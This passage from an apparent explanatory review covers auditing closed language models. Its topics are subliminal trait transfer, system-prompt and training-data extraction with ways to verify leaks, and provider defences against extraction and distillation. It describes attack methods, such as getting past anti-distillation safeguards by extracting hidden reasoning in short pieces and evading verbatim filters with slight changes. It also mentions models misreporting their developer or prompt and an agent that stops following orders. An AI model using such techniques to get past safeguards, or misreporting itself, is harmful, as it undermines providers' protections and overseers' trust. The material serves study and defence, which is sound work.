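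Every AuditBench investigation used the same closed model as the investigator, so the results don't show whether an open model would do as well. The benchmark's Petri conversations also used closed models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 conducting them and Claude Sonnet 4 judging them.

### How a student model picks up a teacher's traits

Distillation might spare auditors from having to guess what to ask. If an open student model picked up a closed teacher's hidden traits along with its answers, an auditor could examine the student freely.

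In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any references to the trait. The effect was reliable in the closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, and also appeared in the open Qwen2.5 7B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

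The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start as the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on experiments with open models. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal states by a roughly constant amount:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{owl}}\oplus x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}}\oplus x)\big]$$

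Here $h$ is the internal state, $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is an unrelated request. This shift, called a steering vector, slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it a preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently, so the same numbers don't push it in that direction. Applying OLMo's own shift for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

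Later work found that a shared starting model isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small open students, under different settings, on number sequences from a teacher that preferred a particular animal. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

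| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The largest gain between Pythia and OLMo was 18.9 points, so transfer between families can be substantial with the right settings. But an auditor of a closed model wouldn't know those settings and wouldn't have a version of the teacher without the trait as a control, so a gain of two or three points would be impossible to interpret.

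### Using an open student to examine a closed teacher

Training an open model on a closed model's unrelated outputs is therefore a poor way to detect hidden traits. The closed model's starting weights are private, so the student would have to start from a different model, such as Llama or Qwen, and would probably pick up little. If the student showed no sign of a trait, the closed model could still have it. Traits don't always transfer even when both models start from the same weights. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for some animals, including raccoons and frogs, didn't pass between copies of the same Qwen model.

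The prospects are better when a closed product runs on an open model with a secret system prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt $s$ that best explains a set of outputs. If the true prompt is $s^*$, the average error for any candidate is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

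$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical, so the true prompt gives the lowest error. The method, SALVE, first uses gradients to find a list of numbers that can replace the prompt. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

SALVE was given 10,000 number sequences that Qwen2.5 7B had written under an instruction to love a particular animal, and in 18 of 20 trials it produced a readable prompt that named the animal. GPT-5.4 mini, asked to propose and refine candidate prompts, never named it. SALVE also worked on some data that had failed to pass the trait to a student model. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the preference by steering the teacher model instead of instructing it, so a trait that came from training might also be harder to recover.

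SALVE requires the same starting model as the teacher, because its calculation assumes that the candidate and the real teacher differ only in their system prompts. If an auditor used Qwen to explain text from Claude, most of the error would come from differences between the two models, and a prompt that reduced the error might describe Claude's general style rather than a secret instruction.

When a teacher's starting model is unknown, training a student on the teacher's ordinary prose is more promising than training it on numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between model families through natural text, even after filtering. An auditor could fine-tune an open student on a wide range of a closed model's replies and then look for traits in the student's weights as well as in its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a trait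 by finding which words the weight changes make more likely, so the auditor needn't guess what to ask. However, the traits in that work passed between models with a shared starting point. The auditor would still need to query the closed model to confirm any trait, since the student might have acquired it from its own earlier training.

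## Checking that a leak is real

A language model asked for its system prompt will usually write something that looks like one, whether or not it has one. It may do the same when asked for a page of training text or the reasoning behind an answer. Because models are good at writing plausible text, the reply alone can't show whether the text existed before the model wrote it. A provider can compare the reply with the original, but everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, and some common kinds are weak.

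### Agreement between repeated attempts

A simple check is to ask again in different words, since a model that is making things up should change its story. Zheng and colleagues turned this idea into the consistency score that decided whether JustAsk had succeeded. They used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the lists for two replies, their similarity is

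$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{e_A\cdot e_B}{\lVert e_A\rVert\,\lVert e_B\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers measured this for two replies to the same extraction strategy and for replies to different strategies, then averaged the results. An average of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction.

StepFun's open model Step3 scored 0.851 for the same strategy and 0.689 for different ones, so it passed with an overall score of 0.770. But it had named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on how the agent asked. It probably passed because most of each reply described general habits, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests, which sound alike whoever the developer is.

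Consistent errors are harder to catch. Eleven models (26.8%) misnamed their developer, and six of them never named the right one under any strategy. Asking those six again would only have made the false answer look more reliable.

JustAsk's success rate also depends heavily on the similarity threshold, which the researchers chose after looking at the scores. All 41 models pass at 0.7, but 90.2% pass at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. Even a threshold of 0.85 can let generic replies through. In the paper's worked example, two replies with a similarity of 0.891 describe an assistant made by "Company Y" that is helpful and honest and declines harmful requests. Almost any chatbot could describe itself that way without a system prompt.

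Zheng and colleagues defend the score by comparing some extractions with real prompts. Other people had recovered the prompts of Claude Code's subagents by decompiling the program (turning its distributed files back into readable code). JustAsk's version of one of these prompts had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text, and its version of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes. So the method can recover the substance of a real prompt. Neither comparison shows how the score behaves when there is no prompt to recover, which may have been the case for many of the 41 models.

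The researchers also argue that their extractions look like real prompts, since 91% contain an explicit order of priorities. But their table of results marks a priority order for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if the 91% figure were right, a model could have learned from public examples how to write a prompt that looks real.

When nobody has published the true prompt, the score measures agreement, not accuracy. It is more useful for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. If repeated attempts produce contradictory rules, the model must have invented at least some of them.

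### Comparing a recovered prompt with the true one

Even a researcher who has the true prompt needs a good way to compare it with the extracted text. Li and colleagues give an example in which the usual measures rank two candidate texts in the wrong order. The true instruction is for an agent to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise the scheduled events. One candidate instructs the agent to refuse to do each of these things. The other paraphrases the true instruction correctly and adds tags around its parts. On ROUGE-L, the refusal instruction scored 84 out of 100 and the paraphrase scored 27.

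The opposite instruction scores well because it keeps every word of the original except "should", in the same order, and adds only seven more, such as "refuse to". If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words, the opposite has 28, and they share 21:

$$\frac{2\times21}{22+28}=0.84$$

BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, also wrongly scored the opposite instruction above the paraphrase, though by a smaller margin (96.7 versus 86.5). System prompts consist largely of permissions and prohibitions, so a measure that is barely affected by the word "refuse" is a poor way to judge them.

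A better method is to split the true prompt into separate claims, such as each tool, limit and prohibition, and count how many the recovered text gets right. The auditor should also count the claims that the recovered text adds, which Li and colleagues' keyword measure does not do.

### Planted prompts, controls and behaviour

An auditor who plants a known system prompt and then attacks it should include details that the model couldn't guess. The 16-character code that Serpa and colleagues planted is an extreme example. If each character could be any of 36 letters and digits, there would be about $8\times10^{24}$ possible codes, so a model would be very unlikely to guess the right one. Made-up tool names and odd limits, such as a maximum of 37 items per order, are also hard to guess and look more like a real prompt.

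JustAsk's tests of defences show how a planted prompt can fail as a check. Zheng and colleagues built the planted prompts from the same models' descriptions of themselves in the earlier test, so a model that ignored its planted prompt and described its ordinary behaviour would have scored well. An earlier design included secrets such as access keys, which a model couldn't have produced by describing itself, but the researchers dropped them because they proved impractical to extract and rarely appear in real prompts.

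The researchers don't report a run with no system prompt, which would have been a useful negative control. In such a run, the auditor removes the planted prompt, repeats the attack, and still scores the reply against that prompt. If an attack scores 0.78 with the prompt and 0.71 without it, most of the 0.78 comes from what the model says about itself anyway, and only the 0.07 difference is evidence of a leak.

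An outsider can't remove the prompt from a finished product, but can compare the recovered text with other products' published prompts. If the text resembles those just as closely, it is probably generic.

An auditor can also check a recovered prompt by comparing behaviour. Li and colleagues give the recovered prompt to a copy of the model, put ordinary questions to both the copy and the real service, and measure how similar the answers are. The auditor doesn't need the true prompt for this, but does need access to the same underlying model. Ordinary questions are a weak test, though, because assistants with quite different instructions can give the same answer to a question such as what the capital of France is.

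The auditor should therefore ask questions whose answers the recovered prompt ought to affect. If the prompt recovered from a shop's chatbot tells it to pass refund requests above £50 to a human, the auditor can ask for refunds of £45 and £55, then try the same requests on the underlying model without the prompt. If only the product treats the two requests differently, that is good evidence that the rule exists, though not that the recovered wording is right. Recovered reasoning has no rules to test in this way, but the auditor can check its length against the number of tokens the provider billed.

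### Searching for training text

The most direct way to check a suspected piece of training text is to find it elsewhere. A researcher indexes a large text collection and searches it for every long run of tokens in the model's output, as Nasr and colleagues did with 50-token runs from ChatGPT. If a run that long matches, the model almost certainly didn't invent the text, unless it is a stock passage such as a software licence.

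Finding a match doesn't show where the model got the text. The same passage may be on hundreds of websites, and a product with web search may have read it a moment earlier, so the tester should turn search off. Failing to find a match proves even less, because outsiders don't have the provider's full training data.

A real leak may also stop working. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, its evidence included 100 articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost exactly. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) report in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer did so by May 2024. They suspect that further training or an output filter is the reason. Anyone who finds a leak should keep the full replies, with the date, model version and settings.

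### Comparing the target with a reference model

If the model won't recite a text, a membership test can still look for signs that the text was in its training data. The tester already has the text and asks whether the target finds it more predictable than it should. An open reference model supplies the expected level of predictability. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, a basic score is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\log p_{\text{target}}(x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\Big]$$

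Suppose the target's log-probability averages −1.2 per token on a blog post and the reference model's averages −2.9. The score is the difference, 1.7, so the target gives each token about 5.5 times as much probability on average. On a nursery rhyme, both models might average −0.3, for a score of 0. This can happen even if the rhyme was in the target's training data, because the reference model predicts it equally well.

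A large, recent target will predict almost any text better than a small reference model, so a positive score isn't enough to show a leak. The tester needs to compare that score with the target's scores on similar texts it has never seen.

The test also needs the target's probability for a text the tester chooses, which no current closed model is known to provide. A provider can still run the test on its own model, but an outsider needs one that works with text alone.

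### Asking a closed model to fill in surprising words

Ravichander and colleagues designed such a test. They use an open model to find words in a passage that would be very hard to guess, then prompt the closed model to fill them in. In one example, the speaker tells someone that they are "basically a hexagon". A model that wasn't trained on the sentence is unlikely to choose "hexagon".

The open model is BERT, which has only 110 million weights. The researchers chose a small model because small models memorise less, so BERT is less likely to find a word predictable just because it has seen the passage. For each word $w$ in context $c$, it computes the surprisal,

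$$I(w)=-\log P(w\mid c)$$

or counts how many other words it considers more likely. The researchers hide the most surprising words one at a time and leave the rest of the passage in place. If the target restores at least two of them, they count the passage as memorised.

The test set had 8,000 excerpts, about half from popular books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The first number in each cell below is precision, the percentage of flagged excerpts that came from the popular books. The second is recall, the percentage of popular-book excerpts that the test flagged.

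| Test | GPT-3.5 (closed) | GPT-4 (closed) | Llama 2 70B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 53.3 / 69.7 | 56.8 / 63.6 | 53.2 / 34.7 |
| Fill in words chosen by BERT | 73.5 / 10.5 | 82.6 / 63.9 | 64.4 / 7.0 |
| Fill in characters' names | 83.1 / 47.2 | 82.2 / 75.3 | 75.8 / 29.6 |

Continuing the passage did little better than guessing, which would have a precision of about 50%. Using the words BERT found surprising worked much better on GPT-4, but found few passages with the other two models. Hiding characters' names, an older method that doesn't need a reference model, worked at least as well on all three. But BERT can also find surprising words in texts without named characters.

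News articles were harder. The researchers tested the 100 articles from the lawsuit alongside 100 CNN articles from 2023, and excluded any hidden word that small open models could guess. In the better of two versions of this test, GPT-4 restored enough words to flag 20 articles, 14 of them from the lawsuit. The same version flagged eight articles for GPT-3.5, only three of them from the lawsuit.

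The researchers also ran a test in which they knew whether the model had seen the text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions published after the model's training data ended. The model restored 6.6% of 258 hidden words before fine-tuning and 84.8% afterwards. The passages were the same both times, so exposure to them must explain the difference. But fine-tuning a model on a small set of questions probably leaves a much stronger trace than including them once among trillions of words.

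Some apparent successes may come from ordinary knowledge. On another set of science questions, GPT-4 correctly filled in the missing word "photosynthesis" in a question about what the process produces. The researchers treat this as slight evidence that it had seen the question, but a model that knew many school science questions could have guessed the word.

### Why many membership tests look better than they are

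The popular books in the book test are older and far more famous than the others, so the two groups differ in more than whether the models were trained on them. A model could learn the names of famous characters from reviews and summaries without being trained on the books themselves. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that differences in date may have affected their results.

The same problem affects much of the earlier research, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often collected texts from before and after a model's training cutoff and treated them as seen and unseen. A test can then succeed by recognising newer topics or vocabulary. Das, Zhang and Tramèr made this point in 2024 with "blind baselines", which sort the texts without querying the model and did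 better than the published tests. Success on those texts is therefore not evidence about the model's training data.

Researchers usually summarise a membership test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Tests on texts separated by date had reported around 0.8, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that performance was close to random. Ravichander and colleagues attribute this partly to training on huge datasets that the models go through only a few times.

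These poor results could have meant that the tests were too simple. Hayes and colleagues therefore tried one of the strongest known methods, LiRA, on open-style models that they trained themselves. LiRA uses many reference models, some trained with the text in question and some without it, to learn what score $s$ to expect in each case. It then computes

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(s\mid x\text{ in training data})}{p(s\mid x\text{ not in training data})}$$

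A result well above 1 suggests that the target was trained on the text, and a result of 1 gives no information. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, using 128 reference models for each main test. They assigned texts to the training data at random, so a text's date or topic couldn't indicate whether it was included.

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass through an appropriately sized dataset. The AUC was 0.699 for the model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. The test worked better with repetition, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. This fits the results for popular books, which a model may see many times in different copies and quotations.

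An outsider testing a closed model would be in a much worse position than Hayes and colleagues, who knew the target's design and drew the reference models' training texts from the same collection as the target's. The outsider would have to use whatever open models were available. The researchers regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker tests could achieve under these conditions. The limit may be higher for the largest commercial models, because bigger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed the same.

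A positive membership test is also weak evidence that anyone could extract the text. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA had rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of those that really were in the training data, even the easiest to extract had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being generated in a single attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering it.

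### What a positive result is worth

Membership tests also become less reliable when most of the texts are not in the training data. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested texts that the target trained on, $t$ the share of those that the test detects, and $f$ the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged text really was in the training data is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

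Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 documents and the target trained on 1% of them. The test detects 20% of training texts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will correctly flag 20 of the 100 training texts and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. Only 20 of the 119 flagged documents, or 17%, were in the training data.

If the target had trained on half of the documents, the same test would be right about 95% of the time. Most published tests use an even split like this, so their precision can be very misleading as a guide to searching a large archive. The test using BERT's words had a precision of 82.6% on GPT-4, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the unseen excerpts. If only 1% of the excerpts had come from the popular books, about 5% of its positive results would have been right.

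LiRA's most confident results have the same weakness. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but so were half of all the texts it tested. If only 1% of the tested texts had been in the training data, about 2% of the texts flagged at the same cut-off would have been training texts.

The right value of $\pi$ depends on what else the tester knows. It may be close to 1 before the test begins for a famous novel that is widely available online, but tiny for an obscure private document.

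Testing many passages from one work can help. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 30 passages from a book should produce about six positives if the book was in the target's training data and 0.3 if it wasn't. DE-COP, a test by Duarte and colleagues that works on closed models, combines evidence across passages in this way. But passages from the same book aren't independent. If the author's style is unusually predictable, the test may wrongly flag many of them.

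### The character document from Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 for its system prompt on the day of its release, without using an open model. The reply referred to a section called "soul_overview", and when Weiss asked for that section, Claude produced a document of about 14,000 tokens on how it should think and behave. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss at first suspected Claude had invented the section, as he was used to Claude models doing.

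Weiss generated the reply ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that people on Reddit also got passages with identical wording.

These replies agreed almost word for word over thousands of words, which is much stronger evidence than a high JustAsk consistency score, because that score can be high for two replies that share no sentences. An invented text of that length would almost certainly vary between replies if the model sampled each token afresh. At temperature zero, however, even an invention would come out much the same each time, so passages that other people had obtained separately were a valuable further check.

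The repetition suggested that Claude had memorised the document, but it did not show who had written it or what it was for. Claude had wrongly presented it as part of the system prompt. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used the document in training.

Willison waited to write about the text until Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that it was "based on a real document" that the company had trained Claude on, including through supervised learning. She said the extracted versions were mostly faithful to the original but not always completely accurate, and she didn't confirm any particular version word for word.

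In January 2026, Anthropic published a full document, which it calls a constitution, and announced it in *Claude's new constitution*. Two employees who shared the announcement wrote that the constitution contained almost everything in the recovered text but was more than twice as long. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens.

Comparing the recovered text with the published version can't show exactly how accurate the extraction was, because Anthropic had continued to revise the document. The recovered text opens by describing Anthropic's mission as developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable". In the published version, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the corresponding sentence is about helping the world make a safe transition. A word-for-word check would need the version Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5.

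## Reducing what the model and its interface give away

A provider can publish information that people would otherwise try to extract, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution. It can also keep sensitive material away from the model, or give the model the material and make it harder to extract. Most defences take the last approach, and they are difficult to evaluate because a defence can stop every known attack and still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

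### Keeping secrets out of system prompts, or publishing them

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, advises them not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it to enforce security. Passwords, access keys and permissions belong in the software around the model. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells its chatbot never to give a discount above 20%. If that instruction is the only check, a customer who extracts the prompt knows which rule to try to get the model to break. If the checkout software also rejects larger discounts, the customer learns the limit but can't exceed it.

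Keeping secrets such as access keys out of the prompt doesn't affect users, and it would have protected the travel planner's mapping key, which Yang and colleagues found in the prompt. The secrets stay safe even if the whole prompt leaks. But this doesn't protect the prompt's wording or the product's design, because the model has to read both.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and xAI publishes Grok's. This lets users see the model's instructions and lets auditors check what they extract against the real text, but attackers can read the prompts too. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers more fully once someone establishes an educational context. An attacker who knows this rule can write a request that meets it. Attackers can often extract such rules anyway, so publication may not help them much.

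### Instructing the model not to reveal its prompt

Many developers add an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this defence on four closed models, using system prompts whose text they knew. They compared it with no defence and with an "attack-aware" instruction, which listed the known types of extraction attempt and told the model how to recognise and answer each one. The scores below measure how close in meaning the extracted text was to the true prompt, so a lower score means better protection.

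| Target (all closed) | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average score by 6.0%, but Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with it than without it. The attack-aware instruction reduced the average by 18.4%.

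These percentages may understate the protection, because a model that kept its planted prompt secret could still score well by describing its usual behaviour. We don't know what such a description would score, but if it scored 0.5, the part of the score due to the leak would have fallen from 0.219 to 0.087, a drop of 60%.

However, the attack-aware instruction had an unusual advantage because it described the kinds of attack used in the test. An attacker who knows about the instruction can try an attack it doesn't describe. The same caution applies to ExtraHerO's poor results against protective instructions, because Li and colleagues didn't design it to get past them.

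A long list of attacks also takes up space in every request, and a model watching for them may refuse to answer a customer who only wants to know what it can do.

Providers can also train a model to resist extraction. OpenAI found that Anthropic's closed models resisted system-prompt extraction as well as, or slightly better than, its own best reasoning models. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaking tests, so resistance to one kind of attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. Resistance can also disappear in a later version. In the test by Serpa and colleagues, GPT-5 did not reveal its secret code but the newer GPT-5.4 did, which is a good reason to repeat the test for every release.

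### Replacing the prompt with a disguised version

ProxyPrompt, a method published in 2025, assumes that the model will eventually repeat its instructions. Zheng and colleagues describe it as rewriting the prompt to hide the original wording while keeping the application working. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its prompt sees only the rewritten version.

A disguised prompt has to produce much the same answers as the original, so an inverter that works from ordinary answers still has much the same evidence to work with. If the disguised prompt also works in someone else's copy of the application, a competitor can use it without seeing the original. Disguising a prompt is therefore more useful for hiding its wording than for preventing imitation.

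### Restricting log-probabilities and token biases

After researchers recovered the final layer of two closed models, OpenAI and Google restricted queries that combined log-probabilities with token biases.

The restriction reduces how much an attacker learns from each query. Five log-probabilities can carry dozens of bits, while seeing only whether a reply changes gives at most one. The attack therefore needed many more queries, but it was still possible.

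A provider could instead add random noise to the log-probabilities. Finding a model's width depends on seeing some singular values drop almost to zero, and noise hides the drop. But if the noise is different each time, an attacker can send the same query repeatedly and average the results. With $n$ repetitions, the typical error shrinks to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in one reply. A hundred repetitions remove 90% of it. To prevent this, the provider has to add the same noise whenever it receives the same prompt.

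These limits also affect developers who aren't attacking anything. A company that sorts customer emails might use a bias to confine the model to the words "complaint" and "enquiry", read the probability of each and send the uncertain cases to a person. Restrictions on using biases and probabilities together make this harder.

Auditors lose more when an interface restricts log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues' method for checking which model an interface is serving needs far more log-probabilities than most providers return, and many membership tests need the probability of a text the tester chooses. Restricting log-probabilities to protect the provider's weights can therefore make an unannounced change of model harder to detect. These restrictions don't stop prompt inversion, because output2prompt needs only the model's text output.

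### Removing duplicates from the training data

If a model reproduces training text in an ordinary reply, hiding its probabilities doesn't help. The provider has to make the model memorise less or block the text before it reaches the user.

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so an easy first step is to remove duplicates before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. The models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

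Deduplication works less well for famous texts. A popular novel may appear in several editions and in thousands of quotations and reviews, and a program that looks for exact copies will miss many of them. A model can also memorise a passage it has seen only once.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by a single training sequence, and let $M$ be the training procedure. For every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

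$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. The developer caps how much each sequence can change the weights in one training step, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap to hide whether any particular sequence was in the training data.

Google's VaultGemma (2025), an open model with 1 billion weights, has an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring $\delta$, this means that no test can multiply the odds that a sequence was in the training data by more than $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a tester initially puts the chance at 1%, no result can raise it above about 7%. An outsider usually has to measure how well a defence works, but this limit follows from the training procedure, so it also applies to attacks that haven't been invented yet.

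Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token openings from its training data and found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Few providers of general-purpose chatbots would accept that loss of quality to protect all their training data, though some might for a smaller model trained on medical or customer records.

The guarantee also weakens quickly with repetition. If a text appears in $k$ sequences, the odds can grow by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the odds for a phone number that appears in ten sequences can grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million, which is too loose a limit to protect the number. Developers therefore have to remove duplicates first, and even then a famous book may still be exposed.

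### Filtering memorised text from replies

A provider with its own training data can index it and block any reply that copies a long enough passage from it. This doesn't require retraining, and it works however the attacker words the request. But it can also block legitimate quotations, such as a clause from a public statute or a standard software licence.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that prevented a model from completing any exact match with its training data. The model still produced close variants of memorised text. A filter that blocks matches of 50 tokens, for example, misses a copy in which every 50th token is changed, even though 98% of the text is intact. A model may make such changes without being asked, and an attacker who knows about the filter can request them.

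A filter that matches text more loosely would catch more of these variants but also block more ordinary writing. The filter's response can leak information too. Gemini's notices named the book it had been about to recite, which revealed more than a plain refusal would have.

Prompt filters are easier to get around, as Dropbox's researchers showed with their version of the repeated-word attack. An auditor should therefore test variants of a reported attack as well as the original prompt.

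### Tying hidden reasoning to its conversation

Until 2026, customers could move encrypted reasoning between conversations, accounts and models. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the blocks used authenticated encryption with associated data. Associated data isn't secret, but decryption fails unless it is the same as when the provider encrypted the text. With a secret key $K$, reasoning $t$ and associated data $a$,

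$$c=\mathrm{Enc}_K(t;a),\qquad \mathrm{Dec}_K(c;a')=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } a'=a\\ \text{error} & \text{if } a'\ne a\end{cases}$$

A provider could include in $a$ the customer's organisation, the model's name and a digital fingerprint of the earlier messages. The block would then fail to decrypt if someone moved it to another account or changed an earlier message. Panfilov and colleagues note that no provider had described its encryption in detail by July 2026, so current systems may work differently.

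IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the closed models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface discards all the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning.

Anthropic has introduced its restrictions model by model, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created since August 31 can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation. This rule doesn't apply to older accounts, so an auditor who tests only with a new account may see stronger protection than some customers have.

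Providers had made the blocks portable so that a customer could start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheaper one, or delete old messages to save space, without losing the reasoning. With strict binding, the model may have to redo that reasoning at the customer's expense. KultureGeek reports that some developers had to adapt their software to Anthropic's changes.

### Stopping a model from repeating its own reasoning

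Binding prevents replay, but the model still reads its reasoning in the original conversation and could be persuaded to repeat it.

Providers therefore add further defences. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, and uses classifiers to check requests and replies. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI also holds back streamed output that might expose reasoning. Otherwise, the customer would receive the start of a leaked passage before the classifier recognised it.

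An agent can also leak its reasoning in the arguments it writes when calling a tool, such as the search terms for a search engine, because the customer's software receives them. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's classifiers now scan these arguments before returning them.

Attackers can adapt to such filters by changing the form of the output. Panfilov and colleagues got past anti-distillation safeguards on the closed GPT-5.6 Luna partly by extracting the reasoning in short pieces. A filter that checks each piece separately may miss the extraction, so it needs to check the whole conversation.

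A model's protection can also vary between the services that sell it. Tom's Hardware reported in the autumn of 2026 that OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted deployments up to the standard of its own products, and needed additional checks against attacks through tool outputs. An auditor should test the model on each service.

Anthropic uses two classifiers to detect extraction attempts and says the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to each request, a company that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, according to KultureGeek. This makes repeated extraction attempts costly, but customers may also have to pay for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

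O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for it and that it often contains the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. Without it, an agent that has stopped following orders may run longer before anyone notices. A summary helps only if it includes the relevant step. But showing all the reasoning would give distillers the material they value most, so providers can't fully satisfy both O'Shei's concerns and the need to prevent distillation.

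### Testing OpenAI's defences against an attacker who adapts

OpenAI tested its updated safeguards with automated attackers that could use only the interface. As OKDIARIO explains, the attackers adapted their approach to the system's responses. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
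|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker who wants training data will use whichever attack works better. If the percentages apply to single attempts, collecting 10,000 traces from the old model would have taken about 18,500 attempts on earlier requests. On the new model, attacking the current request is easier than attacking earlier ones, and collecting the same number of traces would take about 1.1 million attempts. That is 60 times as many, a large improvement but much less than the 270-fold drop in the first row of the table.

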